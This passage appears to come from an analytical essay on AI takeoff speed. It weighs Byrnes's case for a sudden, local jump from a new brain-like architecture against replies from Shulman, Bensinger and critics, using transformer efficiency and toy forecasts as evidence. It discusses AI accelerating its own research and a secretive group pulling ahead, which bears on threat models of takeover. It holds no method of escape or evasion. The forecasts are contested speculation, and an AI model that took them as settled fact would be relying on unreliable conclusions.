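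Money can also smooth progress. AI Impacts imagines guns becoming a hundred times more valuable once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Makers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of the best gun might jump, but buyers' net gain would not, because they would pay so much more for the gun.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two situations in which a jump can still happen. In one, few people are working on the problem, as with powered flight before the Wright brothers. In the other, nothing works until all the parts are in place, as with a nuclear bomb. The essay dismisses the first for AI because AI is so valuable. That seems too quick, because the effort on the right idea could be small even if the total effort on AI is enormous. Companies spend vast sums on language models, but Byrnes expects the new paradigm to come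 from researchers who play with toy models and publish the results freely.

Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but gives some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which has remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and points out that the proof of a hard problem can turn out to be short. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but not that finding it will cause a large jump. Suitcase design also didn't attract billions a year in spending, as AI does. Nuclear chain reactions, which Byrnes calls an arguable case, are the only example that comes close on both counts.

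### Shulman's "additional miracle"

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2021 discussion that it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if a secret algorithm with no weaker predecessors arrived just as AI was starting to speed up its own development. He also pointed out that AI had passed human competence in many areas over decades, and had learned a lot of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a brain seems to use.

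Suppose discoveries of that size come at random about once every 20 years, and AI takes over its own development during a two-year period. The chance of such a discovery in those two years is about 10%. But if AI makes research ten times faster, the two years contain 20 years' worth of research, and the chance rises to 63%. So the coincidence is more likely than it first seems. In that case, though, AI would be transforming research before the discovery, and the world would have had some warning, much as Christiano expects.

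Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that there is only one miracle. If someone invents an AI that can reason about the physical world in general, it will be able to do AI research as well as physics and medicine, so the same discovery starts the self-improvement. Another participant suggested that the two sides started from different assumptions, because people who expect AGI to come from scaling up present systems have no reason to expect a discovery at that point, whereas Bensinger equates AGI with the discovery.

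Shulman's objection does little to weaken Byrnes's argument, which depends only on the discovery of a new architecture. Bensinger conceded that the progress Shulman described was evidence that AI can do a lot before it is fully general. This evidence makes a sudden change from no general ability to full ability less likely, but we can infer little from it about a design that nobody has built yet.

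### Early versions that nobody notices

Byrnes can accept Christiano's claim that weaker versions come first and still expect a jump. Language models already do a great deal, so early versions of a new design would attract little money or attention until they could do something language models can't. He compares them with probabilistic programming, which most people ignore, though it has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses.

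But obscurity alone doesn't produce a jump. Suppose language models score 100 on some measure and gain 10 points a year, while a new design scores 20 and doubles its score every year. After two years the scores are 120 and 80, and after three years they are 130 and 160. The new design overtakes language models during the third year, and the best score rises faster from then on but doesn't jump. Now suppose the new design doesn't work at all until someone adds a missing part in the fourth year, when it scores 320. In this case, which resembles the first flight across the Atlantic, the best score jumps from 130 to 320 in one year.

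Someone who followed the new design from the start would be less surprised by a jump. Grace says people could plausibly have predicted the jump to intercontinental missiles, because rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes and would cross the ocean once they were fast enough. People might get similar warning with a brain-like design, unless its early tests gave no indication of how useful it would become.

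Byrnes's critic replies that developers wouldn't leave an early version of the new design to compete with language models. They would combine the two, or train the new design on human text as well, and so get something useful sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. A part of her brain that made her repeat his words whenever the same situation came up wouldn't help her understand them. The critic answers that language models learn general skills from other people's computer programs, and that people might also learn more from imitation if they could remember as much as the models do.

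Another commenter argues that weaker versions of the human algorithm must have worked, because natural selection builds a brain through many small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless. A third replies that engineers may copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. The steam engine was developed from simpler engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

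The critic also doubts that a simple core means little work. The main ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet developers needed years to turn them into today's systems. This is the strongest objection to Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. Byrnes replies that a smooth rise needs an obstacle that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be. The critic answers that the obstacle is inefficiency, since the first version would work but would need far too much computing power.

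### Was the transformer a jump?

The transformer is the obvious test case, but whether it brought a sudden jump depends on the measure. The share of language models that used transformers rose sharply after 2017, but this happens whenever one product replaces another.

Computing power is a better measure. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the transformer was 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a 77-fold gain is about four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. But that rate includes the transformer's own contribution. In Gundlach's reconstruction, everything else together raised efficiency by only about 23% a year. At that rate, the same gain is 21 years of progress, which is a moderate jump.

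Most people noticed a jump only with ChatGPT in 2022, five years after the transformer appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was no great improvement on its rivals, but that it made AI useful in a new way. They leave open whether crossing the next threshold will take more scale or a new architecture.

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and set off the deep learning boom, was also only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend was based on just two years of data. So neither of the two best-known breakthroughs in modern AI is a clear example of the kind of jump Byrnes predicts. He could answer that both still belong to deep learning and that his new paradigm would be a bigger change.

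### When would a jump be likely?

A new architecture would be most likely to cause a jump if it did nothing useful until its last part was in place. Engineers who copy the cortex might find that it works this way, even though it evolved gradually. The more the partial versions can do, the sooner companies will sell them and the more smoothly AI capabilities will rise.

For a sudden jump, the new design would also have to be hard to combine with language models. Developers have already trained existing models to reason, and they now put recurrent layers into transformers. If they can combine the next idea with language models too, its first effect will probably be a better language model.

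A third condition is that the first working version is already efficient. It could then immediately grow a hundredfold or more on the chips that companies have bought for language models. An inefficient version would need all those chips just to reach human level, and further growth would have to wait for better algorithms or new data centres.

Finally, a jump is more likely if few people are working on the idea or if its inventors keep it secret. Secrecy matters most for Byrnes's claim that the jump would be local. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the new kind of AI once they knew how, so one group could stay ahead only if it moved very quickly or kept the method secret.

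All four conditions could hold, but nobody has shown that any of them will. Even a gradual rise could be quick by ordinary standards. Byrnes allows up to two years, and his critic expects six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. One commenter on the missing-ingredient argument gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough within a single month will take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level, and about a 40% chance to the milder possibility that very powerful AI will arrive while progress is much faster than before because of an idea less than a year old.
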